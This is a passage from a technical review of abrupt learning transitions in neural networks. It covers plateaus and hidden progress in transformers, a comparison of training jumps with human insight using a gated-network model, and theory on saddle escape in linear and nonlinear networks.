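Hoffmann and colleagues extended their hidden-step explanation to induction heads and masked language models. They also built a two-step task whose input is just four numbers from 0 to 10. If exactly one of the first two numbers is odd, the answer is the third number; otherwise, it is the fourth. A single-layer transformer improved abruptly on this task in three of five runs.

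The proposal fits in-context learning well, because the network has to find the right place in the input before it can copy from it, and nothing in the training data marks that place. It fits the selector task less well, because the selector is given in the input and the network only has to combine it with the base string. Sahasrabudhe also tried a version with two selectors, one to choose among five groups and the other among four answers within the group. Learning to use just one of them would have left the loss at ln 4 or ln 5. Instead, the loss fell from ln 20 to nearly zero with no plateau in between.

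Gopalani and Hu test this more broadly, using seven tasks in which a transformer outputs a sequence. The entries in the last column are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Task | Output during the plateau | Intermediate answer without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder a sequence as instructed | A wrong order | Which position to copy from |
| Add two numbers of several digits | Only the leading digit right | The carries |
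| Count how often each element occurs | Almost entirely repetition | Which elements match |
| Running total | Only the first output right | None, because the previous total is itself an output |
| Sum of neighbouring pairs | Only the first output right | None |
| Copy or reverse a sequence | Repetition; the plateau is very brief | None |

The hidden step is hard to identify for the running total and the sum of neighbouring pairs. Having to find which inputs to use does not easily explain their plateaus, because copying and reversing also require this and have very brief plateaus.

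Another explanation, which fits more of these tasks, is that a long plateau occurs when several pieces of information are useful only in combination. This idea is close to the globality degree of Lotfi and colleagues. In copying, each input digit determines its output digit. But knowing one of two numbers barely helps to predict their sum modulo 17, and knowing one handwritten digit in the clothing task doesn't help to predict which picture counts. In the matrix task, any two entries are uncorrelated, so no weighted sum of the visible entries predicts a blank better than 0 does. The network has to multiply the entries or combine them in some other nonlinear way. Likewise, a purely linear network's loss stayed at ln K on the selector task for all 30,000 training steps.

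There are exceptions to this. When Gopalani and colleagues trained a small GPT, a transformer that takes the incomplete matrix as input and then outputs the full one, the sudden drop came when it learned to copy the visible entries, each of which requires only one input. BERT had learned to copy them early on, probably because it outputs each answer at the entry's own position and doesn't need information from elsewhere. The "colour or clothing" variant of the image task is another exception, since it also requires combining two digits but has only a short plateau.

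## Do these jumps resemble human insight?

The name "Eureka-moment" compares a jump in training to human insight, in which someone suddenly sees how to solve a problem. Psychologists have studied insight since the 1910s, when Wolfgang Köhler watched the chimpanzee Sultan try to reach a banana that hung too high. Sultan gave up jumping for it, paced about, then suddenly seized a box, tipped it towards the banana and sprang from it. Löwe (2024) recounts in *Insight under the learning lens* that later psychologists described insight as a way out of an impasse, in which the solver cannot think how to proceed. Many attributed insight to restructuring, a change in how the solver represents the problem, and some proposed that it needs a different process from gradual learning.

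Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, tested whether a system that learns only gradually can produce the same behaviour. They gave one task to 99 people and a simplified version of it to 99 very small networks. For each group, they compared whether only some found a better strategy, how long they took to find it, and how abruptly their performance improved.

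### A shortcut that appears halfway

On each trial, participants saw a cloud of 200 moving dots for two seconds and pressed one of two keys. Some dots moved together in one of four diagonal directions, and the rest moved at random. Participants had to learn from feedback after each answer which two directions required the left key and which two the right. The share of dots moving together eventually varied between 5% and 45%. On the hardest trials, people were right only about 60% of the time.

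The dots were all orange or all purple. For the first 400 trials, the colour was random. Then, without announcement, orange always went with the left key and purple with the right. Anyone who noticed this rule could ignore the motion and get even the hardest trials right. After another 400 trials, the experimenters asked participants whether they had used the colour, and then told them the rule.

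The 99 people had all learned the motion rule well. Löwe and colleagues excluded another 96 who scored below 85% on the easier trials, but note that earlier studies without this requirement found similar switches.

To detect a switch, they fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials:

accuracy at time t = y_min + (y_max − y_min)/(1 + e^(−m(t − t_s)))

The curve rises from y_min to y_max and is steepest at time t_s, where its slope is m(y_max − y_min)/4. The researchers corrected each person's slope for how well the curve fitted, then compared it with the slopes of 20 other people for whom the colour stayed random throughout. Anyone with a steeper slope than all 20 counted as having switched. They did the same for the networks, using 99 control networks.

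This procedure produces few false alarms. If the colour made no difference to anyone, each participant would have a 1 in 21 chance of beating all 20 controls, so about five of the 99 people would by chance be counted as switching. For the networks, the expected number is about one.

A steep rise is an imperfect sign of conscious insight. Of the 49 people whose rise was steep enough to count as a switch, 39 said they had used the colour and 10 said they had not. Another 18 said they had used it, but their rise was not steep enough.

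### Similar curves in people and networks

| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Switched strategy | 49 of 99 | 46 of 99 |
| Average delay after the colour became useful (standard deviation) | 130 trials (95) | 175 trials (105) |
| Accuracy on the hardest trials just before and just after the switch | 62%, then 83% | 66%, then 86% |

The abruptness in the last row is partly a result of selection, since Löwe and colleagues selected the runs with the steepest rises. It is more telling that many people changed within a few trials, or about 15 to 30 seconds. They also answered faster after the switch, by about 150 milliseconds on the hardest trials, and response times played no part in the selection.

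The delays varied widely in both groups, but the shape of their distribution is uncertain. Löwe and colleagues report that it did not differ significantly from a uniform distribution, in which a switch is equally likely at any time. An earlier version of the study, *Regularised neural networks mimic human insight* (2023), reported that it did not differ significantly from a normal one. Each group had fewer than 50 switches, too few to tell which distribution is right.

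The share of people and networks that switched includes only those that did so within about 400 training trials, and the others might have switched with more training.

### A network with four adjustable numbers

Each network has one input for motion, x_m, and one for colour, x_c. A positive input points to one key and a negative input to the other. The network multiplies each input by a weight, w, and by a second number called a gate, g, and adds the results:

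output = g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + η

Here η is random noise, and the sign of the output is the network's answer. Training changes only the two weights and the two gates, which all start at 0.01. Löwe and colleagues set the strength of the motion input separately for each network, so that its accuracy before the switch matched one particular person's at each level of difficulty.

After every trial, training adjusts the four numbers to reduce this loss:

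½(output − y)² + λ(|g_m| + |g_c|)

The correct answer, y, is +1 or −1. The second term is an L1 penalty with strength λ = 0.07, a form of regularisation that pulls each gate towards 0 with the same force however small the gate is. Each update also adds a little random noise to all four numbers.

While the colour is random, it does not help reduce the error, so the penalty keeps the colour gate near 0. With the gate closed, changing the colour weight has almost no effect on the output, so the error hardly affects the weight. It drifts with the noise, and nothing pulls it back. By the time the colour becomes useful, some networks have a large colour weight behind a closed gate.

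The gate then opens if the error's gradient on it is larger than the penalty's, which requires |x_c| × |w_c| × e > λ, where e is the size of the remaining error. The colour input has an average size of 0.22, so with an error near 1 the weight must exceed about 0.07/0.22 = 0.32. Once the gate opens, the weight grows too. Each makes the other more effective, much as the three numbers do in Reddy's model, and accuracy rises quickly.

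The measurements fit this account. When the colour became useful, the average size of the colour weight was 1.2 in networks that later switched and 0.4 in the others, while the colour gates were close to 0 in both groups. Löwe and colleagues then gave 99 new networks the average weights of those that had switched, and 71% of them switched, compared with 46% before. The colour weight therefore affects whether a network switches but does not fully determine it.

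They call these weights "silent knowledge", which seems too generous. The colour had been random until then, so the weights could not contain information about which colour went with which key. A large weight of either sign works, because the gate can take the same sign. Before the change, the network has only a random head start in learning about colour.

### What the switches depend on

Without noise in the updates, no network switched. As Löwe and colleagues increased the noise, the share of networks that switched rose to 100%. Noise in the colour weight and gate alone was enough to produce switches, whereas noise in the motion weight and gate alone had very little effect. Noise matters because the colour weight otherwise stays far too small to open the gate, however long training lasts. With noise, the weight keeps drifting, so many of the networks that failed to switch would probably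 have done so with longer training.

The exact effect of the noise is less clear. In this test, the share of networks that switched reached its maximum at a noise standard deviation of about 0.05, but only 46% switched in the main experiment, which also used 0.05. The article does not explain the difference.

Löwe and colleagues also conclude that momentary noise matters more than accumulated noise, because the average accumulated noise in the colour weights was similar in networks that later switched and those that didn't. But positive and negative values cancel out in that average. According to figures in Löwe's thesis, the standard deviation of the accumulated noise when the colour became useful was 0.8 in networks that later switched and 0.5 in the others, which suggests that accumulated noise did matter.

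The gates let a weight grow without affecting the answer. In a version without gates, the colour weight grew exponentially once the colour became useful. Löwe and colleagues take this as evidence that gates and their penalty are necessary for the delays to vary so much between networks.

To find out whether the type of penalty matters, they replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which pulls less as a gate gets smaller, or removed it entirely. They also tried larger networks with a hidden layer of 48 units between input and output. The thesis gives these results:

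| Penalty on the gates | Small networks that switched | Average delay in small networks | Larger networks that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 46% | 175 trials | 18% |
| L2 | 96% | about 100 trials | 52% |
| None | 99%, less abruptly | 70 trials | 79% |

Small networks with an L2 penalty also switched abruptly, so abrupt switches do not require an L1 penalty. In the small networks, the L1 penalty mainly made switches later and less common. The larger networks weaken Löwe and colleagues' conclusion that only L1 networks show all three features of human insight. Under every type of penalty, some of the larger networks failed to switch, and the L2 penalty produced the share closest to the human 49%.

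### How far the comparison goes

Löwe and colleagues limit their claim to behaviour. They write that present-day machines lack awareness of their own thinking and so "clearly do not have the capacity to have aha-moments", and they present the network as a conceptual model, not a realistic one of the brain. They argue that abrupt, delayed and selective improvement does not require a special insight process. One working example is enough to establish this, so a sudden jump in someone's performance is poor evidence for such a process, although people may still have one.

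The close match between 49 and 46 switches adds little support for a shared mechanism, because the model is adjustable enough that it could have matched many other human results. Löwe and colleagues chose the learning rate to match people's average learning speed and set λ arbitrarily. A larger λ makes switches rarer and later, and changing the noise can move the share that switch anywhere from 0% to 100%.

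The networks also did not predict which people would switch. Each network had the same starting accuracy as one person, but networks paired with people who switched were no more likely to switch than the others. This would be expected if chance determines who switches, but it leaves only group averages and the shapes of curves as evidence of a resemblance, and many mechanisms could produce those.

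One of the control experiments suggests that people and the network switch by different mechanisms. Löwe and colleagues told participants the motion rule and, after some practice, stopped telling them whether each answer was right. About a fifth still switched abruptly to using the colour. The network as designed could not do this, because every update uses the correct answer. People might have used their confident answers on easy trials in place of feedback, but the model would need an added mechanism to do the same.

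The task also differs from most insight problems because participants were not looking for a new solution, and their old strategy still worked on the easier trials. The hard trials do not seem to have prompted a search either. When the experimenters introduced them only after the colour had become useful, people did just as well on them by the end. Löwe and colleagues liken the delay to an impasse because participants were unaware of the alternative. Psychologists disagree about whether insight requires an impasse, and some point to realisations that come when nobody has posed a problem.

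In this respect, the image transformers of Hoffmann and colleagues look more like Sultan. They were stuck on a task they had not yet solved, and the full rule was available in the data from the start. In the dot task, the better strategy did not exist until halfway through.

The same group has since studied whether sleep helps people find the colour rule. In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments* (2025), participants who had not found it took a break in which they could nap. According to Cosmos' *The science behind ‘sleeping on it’*, 85.7% of those who reached the deeper N2 stage then found the rule, compared with 63.6% of those who slept only lightly and 55.5% of those who stayed awake. The study had no comparison group without a break, according to Smithsonian magazine.

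The researchers also linked insight to the slope of the brain's electrical spectrum, which earlier work had indirectly connected to regularisation. This is weak support for the network model, because stronger regularisation made switches rarer in the networks. More regularisation during sleep would therefore not by itself explain why more people found the rule.

It is also uncertain how much of the mechanism applies to larger networks. Löwe and colleagues call scaling an open issue, and even their larger networks had just 48 hidden units. Ordinary transformers commonly use weight decay, which, like the L2 penalty, pulls less on a weight as it shrinks. In the small networks, that kind of penalty led to early switches in nearly every run, so it would not explain why some transformers stay on a plateau for hundreds of epochs. Measuring transformers' weights during the plateau can directly test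 the more general possibility that weights change for a long time before they affect the answers.

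## What changes inside the network before the loss falls?

While the loss is flat, a network's answers are not improving on average, but its weights keep changing. Some of this change is noise. Researchers call any part that brings the network closer to the full solution "hidden progress", and they look for it with measures that start to change while loss and accuracy still look flat.

### Bits that help only together

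The idea became prominent in 2022 with *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, in which Barak, Edelman and colleagues studied a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of n random bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of k particular bits, and the network must learn which ones from examples. With n = 50 and k = 3, the label might be x₄ · x₁₇ · x₃₁, one of 19,600 possible products of three bits.

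Knowing only two of the three relevant bits does not help predict the label. The product x₄ · x₁₇ equals the label when x₃₁ is +1 and has the opposite sign when x₃₁ is −1, so it is right half the time. The same is true of any rule based on the other 49 bits, because flipping x₃₁ always flips the label.

A network can also use all three relevant bits weakly, but this barely lowers the loss. If its output is proportional to the product of three weights, one for each bit, then weights at a tenth of their final size produce an output at a thousandth of its final size.

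Gradient descent can still find the relevant bits. In the simplest example, k = 2, the label is x₁ · x₂, and a single ReLU neuron outputs a weighted sum of the bits if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The gradient on the weight of bit i is proportional to the average of label · xᵢ over the inputs that make the sum positive. For x₁, this is the average of x₂, because x₁² = 1. If x₂ has a positive weight, it is more often +1 than −1 among these inputs, so the average is above 0. For an irrelevant bit such as x₃, it is the average of x₁ · x₂ · x₃, which is much closer to 0. With 51 equal weights, the gradient on a relevant weight is 49 times as large as on an irrelevant one.

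When a network learns a sparse parity, where the label is the parity of k of the n input bits, the gradients on the weights for those k bits differ slightly from the gradients on the other weights. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap and show that training gradually amplifies it. With a larger k, the gradients on the relevant weights are weaker and the plateau is longer. The number of training steps grows as a power of n, and the exponent increases with k.

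Barak and colleagues measured progress by the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, max |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|. This grew during the plateau, while the loss showed no sign of learning. On its own, the growth is weak evidence of hidden progress, since noise also moves weights away from their starting values. But the timing of the transitions also counts against the main alternative, that training searches blindly until it happens on the right bits. A blind search would sometimes succeed very early, and they saw no such early successes across many seeds.

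Some wide networks that compute polynomials of their inputs learned parity without a plateau.

### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues looked for hidden progress in grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but took about 10,000 epochs to generalise to the other pairs. The team then worked out from the final weights how the network adds.

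The method resembles adding hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The hand starts at 270°, turns another 150° and reaches 420°, which is the same position as 60°, where the 2 is. With 113 numbers on the clock, adding 1 turns the hand by 360°/113, or about 3.2°. The network uses several clocks at once, and on each, adding 1 turns the hand by k times that angle, for a different whole number k. In the main run, the network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies.

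The network can calculate the position of the hand by multiplying. With w = 2πk/113,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar formula gives the sine. The embedding, which turns each input number into a list of values, supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The attention layer and the MLP (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately after attention) multiply and combine them. The output layer then scores each possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five clocks. Each cosine is 1 when c is the correct sum.

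Using several clocks makes the correct answer stand out. On a single clock with steps of 3.2°, the correct answer scores 1 and the next number 0.998. If the five clocks count equally, the scores are 5 and −1.97.

The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the finished network's output scores. Removing any one of the key frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the finished network does depend on these frequencies.

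### From memorising to adding

Knowing the final method, Nanda and colleagues could look for it earlier in the same run. They defined two measures:

- The restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the output scores. It shows how well the rotation method already works by itself.
- The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are missing. It shows how well the network does on these pairs without rotation, which means mostly from memory.

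They used these measures to divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Ordinary loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Falls on training pairs, stays high on unseen pairs | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Flat on both | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup (9,400–14,000) | Drops suddenly on unseen pairs | Keeps falling | Levels off |

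The hidden progress happens in the middle phase. The training loss barely changes, but removing the key frequencies does more and more damage, so the network must be replacing memorisation with rotation. Accuracy on unseen pairs stays low, apparently because the memorised part still distorts the scores. In the last phase, weight decay removes most of that part. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, these networks did not grok.

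Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual "rather than being a sudden shift". Their restricted loss supports this better than their other measures do. The weights became concentrated on a few frequencies mainly during cleanup, when their overall size also fell most sharply, so part of the internal change was fairly abrupt. The restricted loss also can't be computed until the run is over, because it depends on which frequencies the network ends up using.

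Later work supports the rotation picture but finds that the details vary. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings produces different circuits for the same task. One-layer networks without attention used about n/2 frequencies for addition modulo n, far more than one-layer transformers did. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how such circular representations arise from random starting weights in two-layer networks.

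In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) used a measure that does not depend on the final frequencies. They trained a network with one hidden layer to add modulo 31, using 20 seeds. At intervals, they fitted a separate output layer to the hidden layer's activations on the training pairs and tested it on unseen pairs. They kept this separate layer out of the network, so it did not affect training.

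Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the network got every training pair right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while its accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 0% to between 92% and 98%. The refitted output layer first scored 90% on unseen pairs at update 6,500 in every run. The network itself reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665, depending on the run. For at least about 3,000 updates, the hidden layer already contained enough information to add most unseen pairs, but the network's own output layer did not use it well.

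The result is clean partly because Kumar and Sankaranarayanan chose the modulus, settings and time window after a search on other runs. When they trained similar networks with moduli of 47, 61 and 101, none of the ten runs for each modulus met their criterion for generalising while the loss stayed nearly flat. The order of events also varies. In all 30 of their transformer runs, the refitted output layer reached 50% accuracy later than the network did. Useful features that form before the output layer can use them are therefore only one form of hidden progress.

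### Attention during the plateau

In these addition experiments, the network had already fitted its training data. Gopalani and Hu measured hidden progress in a task where training and test performance improve together. In this task, which they call the moving-window sum, the network copies the first number and then adds each neighbouring pair modulo 17. If the input starts with 3, 9 and 12, the correct output starts with 3, 12 and 4.

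Each output depends on at most two inputs, so the ideal attention pattern is easy to specify. Gopalani and Hu measure how close the network is to it with the attention progress measure, which is the share of attention that goes to the right inputs:

APM = Σ |Aᵢⱼ| over the correct pairs (i, j) / Σ |Aᵢⱼ| over all pairs

Here Aᵢⱼ is the attention that output position i gives to token j. The absolute values are necessary because attention can be negative in the main experiments, which don't use a softmax. Gopalani and Hu omitted it so that it could not be the cause of the plateau.

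The attention progress measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8 during training, more gradually than accuracy did. Between about steps 50 and 150, it increased noticeably while the loss hardly fell.

The outputs early in the plateau were very repetitive. After about 50 steps, roughly 80% of them were the same as the next one, compared with about 6% in correct answers. The hidden states, the lists of numbers from which the network computes its outputs, had also become nearly parallel, which Gopalani and Hu call representation collapse. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The hidden states averaged about 0.95, excluding the first output, which the network already got right.

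These two findings are closely related, since nearly parallel hidden states lead to nearly the same scores for every output. Both were absent before training, appeared within the first steps, and faded as attention improved. The similarity was high only after the attention layer, so the collapse arises there and not in the embeddings.

Transformers seem to learn repetition easily. When the correct answer was the first input number repeated sixteen times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. In the running-total task, where the correct output never has the same number twice in a row, the network did not repeat numbers consecutively. It still used only a few different numbers, and the average cosine similarity rose to 0.8.

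Gopalani and Hu also looked for collapse in language models, using checkpoints from early in training. They gave 100 school science questions to four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights and had them generate eight tokens for each question. The average cosine similarity between the hidden states was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many of the answers were one token repeated, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and about 0.43 at step 600.

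Repeated text might explain the similar hidden states, but the Pythia results were much the same when the models picked their tokens at random according to their predicted probabilities. The checks therefore show that collapse also occurs in larger models trained on ordinary text, but not that it delays learning there, because Gopalani and Hu did not alter these models or link the collapse to a plateau.

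### Changing the attention

Better attention could end the plateau or merely coincide with whatever does. Gopalani and Hu tested this on the moving-window sum task by multiplying the attention to the correct inputs by a constant c during training. With c = 10 from the first step, the network learned the task sooner, and the cosine similarity peaked at only about 0.6. With c = 0.5 or 0.2, it learned the task much later and repeated itself for longer.

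In a second experiment, they started with some weights from a finished run, kept these fixed and trained the rest of the network from random values:

| Weights taken from the finished run | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Embeddings and the attention weights that determine where to attend | Much faster learning, no significant plateau |
| The same, plus the other attention weights | Slightly faster still |
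| MLP | Long plateau and collapse |
| Embeddings and output layer | Long plateau and collapse |

The comparison between attention and the MLP is not quite fair. The trained attention weights work from the first step because they depend only on the embeddings, which Gopalani and Hu supplied with them. The trained MLP is suited to the output of a trained attention layer but receives the output of a random one, so its failure to help does not show that the MLP is easy to learn. Better evidence is that the network quickly learned a new MLP once it had the right attention.

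Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that slow learning of attention causes the plateau in this task. The role of representation collapse is less clear, because every change to the attention affected both the collapse and the plateau. Collapse could prolong the plateau or be a harmless side effect of poor attention.

A study of a different learning rule suggests caution about attributing the plateau to the collapse of hidden states. In *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment*, Reddy, Sabatini and Safaai (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error to each hidden layer through fixed random weights instead of backwards through the network's own weights, as in ordinary training. The hidden states became nearly parallel, and the loss stayed on a plateau for several hundred steps.

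Networks trained with the Adam optimiser collapsed further than those trained with plain gradient descent, but learned faster. Strengthening the feedback also deepened the collapse and shortened the plateau. The collapsed hidden states still contained most of the information about which digit was which, although the output layer was slow to learn from it.

The collapse of hidden states and slow learning are related, since Reddy and colleagues found that starting the output layer at the correct class frequencies reduced the collapse and sped up learning. But similar hidden states alone are a poor guide to how long a plateau will last. It is unknown whether this also holds for transformers under ordinary training.

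### A theorem about polar updates

In September 2026, Kumar proved that a network can learn exactly the right features while its loss is still flat. The theorem, in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, concerns polar updates, an idealised version of the Muon optimiser.

Plain gradient descent takes smaller steps when the gradient is smaller. A polar update uses only the gradient's directions. It writes the gradient of a weight matrix W as AΣBᵀ, where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strength of each direction, and then sets all the nonzero strengths to 1:

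W(t + 1) = W(t) − η ABᵀ

If the gradient has M nonzero components, the step has length η√M, however small the gradient is. The weights therefore keep moving on a plateau, though this alone does not mean the network is learning anything useful.

In the theorem, the network has to learn a target that depends on only r directions of a p-dimensional input. For example, the input might be 640 numbers and the target might depend on only ten weighted sums of them. To find the directions the network uses, Kumar calculates how its output changes with small changes to the input and averages the result over all inputs. This gives a matrix whose r leading eigenvectors are the directions to which the network is most sensitive. At the start of training, the network is equally sensitive to all directions. At a later step, its r leading directions span exactly the same space as the target's r directions,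 although the loss is still within 1% of its initial value. The loss then falls by at least 3% of the target's variance.

The proof requires several assumptions:

- The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a sum of ReLU functions of r perpendicular directions. There must be at least two such directions, and p must be at least 64r and at least r + 400.
- The network has one hidden layer with infinitely many units. Each update uses the exact average loss over all possible inputs, so there is no sampling noise.
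- The initial hidden weights are large compared with the step size.
- The output weights are equal, fixed and sufficiently small. Only a constant added to the output is refitted at every step.

The result depends largely on the small output weights. The network multiplies the hidden layer's output by these weights, so the hidden layer can change a lot with hardly any effect on the loss. Shrinking the weights further can make the plateau arbitrarily long. The theorem proves that features can change while the loss barely does, but not that ordinary plateaus have this cause.

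Kumar also trained finite networks in 33 settings. For thousands of steps, the loss alternated between higher and lower values from one step to the next, while the network's directions generally moved closer to those of the target. The theorem does not cover this alternation. In 29 of the 33 settings, the network's alignment with the target direction it had recovered least well was still improving in the second half of training. But in three settings with 16 or more target directions, this alignment ended below 0.2 (1 is perfect).

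In deeper networks, Kumar could create or end the plateau by changing which layers were trainable. When only the first layer was trainable, the loss, averaged over pairs of steps, stayed within 5% in almost all runs, while alignment improved by 0.38 to 0.53. Unfreezing the later layers partway through lowered the loss. The momentum settings that Kumar tested disrupted this effect in deep networks, as did the approximation to polar updates that Muon uses in practice, so it is unclear how often the effect occurs in real training with Muon.

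Kumar's *Awakening of the Buddha* (September 2026) proves a related result for ordinary gradient descent on all of a network's weights, provided the initial weights are very small. In an experiment with 50 seeds and a target that the main theorem does not cover, alignment with the target's directions rose from 0.028 to 0.986 within 200 updates, and the error of a refitted output layer fell from 0.829 to 0.455. The loss was still close to its initial value of 1. The theorem gives no practical estimate of the network size or amount of data required.

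### Is the learning sudden, or only the score?

Some of the suddenness comes from measuring accuracy, which can turn a smooth improvement into a jump, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves. But the loss also drops abruptly in the selector task and the moving-window sum.

Steady changes in the weights can produce a steep change in the loss. In the earlier parity example, the output is proportional to the product of three weights. If all three grow from zero at a constant rate, the output reaches only 12.5% of its final size when they are halfway to their final values, and gains the other 87.5% in the second half. Measured by the weights, learning is therefore more gradual than the fall in the loss and starts much earlier.

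Some changes inside the network are sudden too. In modular addition, the weights change rapidly during the cleanup phase, and in BERT, attention to grammatically linked words appeared abruptly, shortly before the model's grammar improved. How smooth an internal change looks also depends on the measure. Researchers usually define progress measures after they know the final solution, and they can often find one that rises smoothly.

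Interventions are better evidence than smooth curves because they show whether the measured change affects the transition. In the moving-window sum, intervening on attention does affect it, which is good evidence that learning where to attend is the slow part of that task. Gopalani and Hu leave open why this takes the network so long.

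## Why can a loss stay flat for so long and then fall quickly?

A loss can stay flat while the network learns steadily, if the rate of learning is proportional to how much the network has already learned. The network starts with almost nothing learned, so its progress takes a long time to show in the loss. A model with only two weights can demonstrate this.

### A model with two weights

The model multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct output is the input itself. The product ab should therefore be 1, and the loss is ½(1 − ab)². If the training steps are very small, gradient descent approaches a continuous motion called gradient flow, in which each weight moves down the slope of the loss:

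da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

As with the gates and weights in the networks of Löwe and colleagues, the error hardly moves either number while the other is tiny. If the weights start out equal, they stay equal, and their product s = ab obeys:

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

For small s this is nearly ds/dt = 2s, so s doubles about every 0.35 units of time. The early doublings barely reduce the loss. When s rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a hundredfold increase, the loss falls only from 0.500 to 0.490.

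The exact solution is s/(1 − s) = e^(2t) · s₀/(1 − s₀), where s₀ is the starting value. Setting s to one half gives the waiting time:

t = ½ ln((1 − s₀)/s₀)

This is about 4.6 for s₀ = 10⁻⁴ and 9.2 for s₀ = 10⁻⁸. The rise from 10% to 90% takes ½ ln 81 ≈ 2.2 in both cases, because s/(1 − s) must grow from 1/9 to 9. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the plateau without slowing the drop, so the drop looks more abrupt on a graph of the whole run.

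The plateau lies near a saddle point at a = b = 0. From there, the loss falls if the two weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. Training alone moves the weights away from the saddle, unless they start exactly on a path that leads into it, such as a = −b.

A third weight makes the wait much longer. The loss is now ½(1 − abc)², and with equal weights da/dt = a²(1 − a³). While a is small, it grows at a rate of about a², so the wait is roughly 1 divided by the starting weight:

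| Starting value of every weight | Wait with two weights | Wait with three weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | about 100 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | about 10,000 |

If only one weight starts small and the others start near 1, there is no plateau, because the small weight affects the output from the beginning.

### From two weights to larger networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the same kind of equation for deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. They found long plateaus followed by rapid transitions, even though such a network computes the same function as a single matrix.

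Their solution splits the relation between inputs and outputs into independent components. In a network with one hidden layer, each component follows ds/dt = 2s(σ − s), where σ is the component's strength. The exact solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and that the initial weights already line up with the components.

This also explains how a plateau can occur at a partial solution. Suppose one component has strength 1, another has strength 0.2, and both start at s = 10⁻⁴. The first is half learned at time 4.6 and the second at about 19. In between, the loss stays near 0.02 because the network has learned the strong component, while the weak one is growing but is still too small to lower the loss noticeably.

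Linear networks cannot solve tasks such as the selector task, so it matters whether the result carries over to nonlinear ones. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove that it does for the first plateau of many such networks. In their theorem, the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the remaining layers start at ordinary size. The time to leave the plateau then grows as follows when ε shrinks:

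- for r = 1, it stays roughly constant;
- for r = 2, it grows as ln(1/ε);
- for r of 3 or more, it grows as 1/ε^(r−2).

These are the rules of the two-weight and three-weight models, with r replacing the number of weights. Layers that start at ordinary size change the plateau's length only by a constant factor, so a deep network need not have a long plateau.

The wait is also inversely proportional to Γ, the size of the average of input times target. Γ measures how well a weighted sum of the inputs predicts the target. Two features of the target can partly cancel in this average, which lengthens the wait even if each feature is as strong as before.

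The theorem assumes gradient flow on the average squared error, a single output and a smooth activation function that is 0 at 0 and has a positive slope there. Tanh and GELU meet these conditions, but ReLU does not because it has a kink. Rawal and DeWeese tested the rules on networks with r from 1 to 6 and on targets built from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They fitted one constant for each r from a single starting scale, and the times predicted for the other scales closely matched the measured times. They also found close agreement with ordinary gradient descent and with random batches.

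The theorem's main limitation is that it requires Γ to be greater than 0. In sparse parity Γ is 0, because the bits help only in combination, so the theorem does not apply. The same is true of many other tasks with long plateaus. The theorem also covers only the first plateau, whereas the transformer in the clothing task gets stuck later, after it has learned to recognise the clothes.

In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) study a case in which Γ is 0. The target is the average of p* squared weighted sums of the inputs. Reversing the sign of every input leaves the target unchanged, so no plain weighted sum predicts it. The network has p hidden units of the same squared form. It is trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a random example or batch, and it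 sees each training example only once.

The hidden weights first adjust their overall size, which lowers the loss somewhat, and then the plateau begins. Progress on the plateau depends on the overlap between each hidden unit's weights and the target's weights. With N inputs, random starting weights give an overlap of about 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. Each overlap then grows exponentially, independently of the others.

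The improvement in the loss depends on the squared overlaps and, with the learning rate adjusted to the network's width, grows as e^(16t/p*). Since the squared overlaps start near 1/N, the plateau should last roughly (p*/16) ln N. Its length is therefore proportional to p*, which is larger for more complex targets. Extra hidden units shorten the plateau only a little, by making it more likely that one of them starts with a relatively large overlap.

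Bocchi and colleagues derive this for infinitely many Gaussian inputs and a very small learning rate, but simulations with 10,000 inputs closely matched their equations. They also show that the plateau is a saddle where the loss curves downward in very few directions. With 10,000 inputs, p = 6 and p* = 3, there is only about one such direction for every 3,300 in which the curvature is zero.

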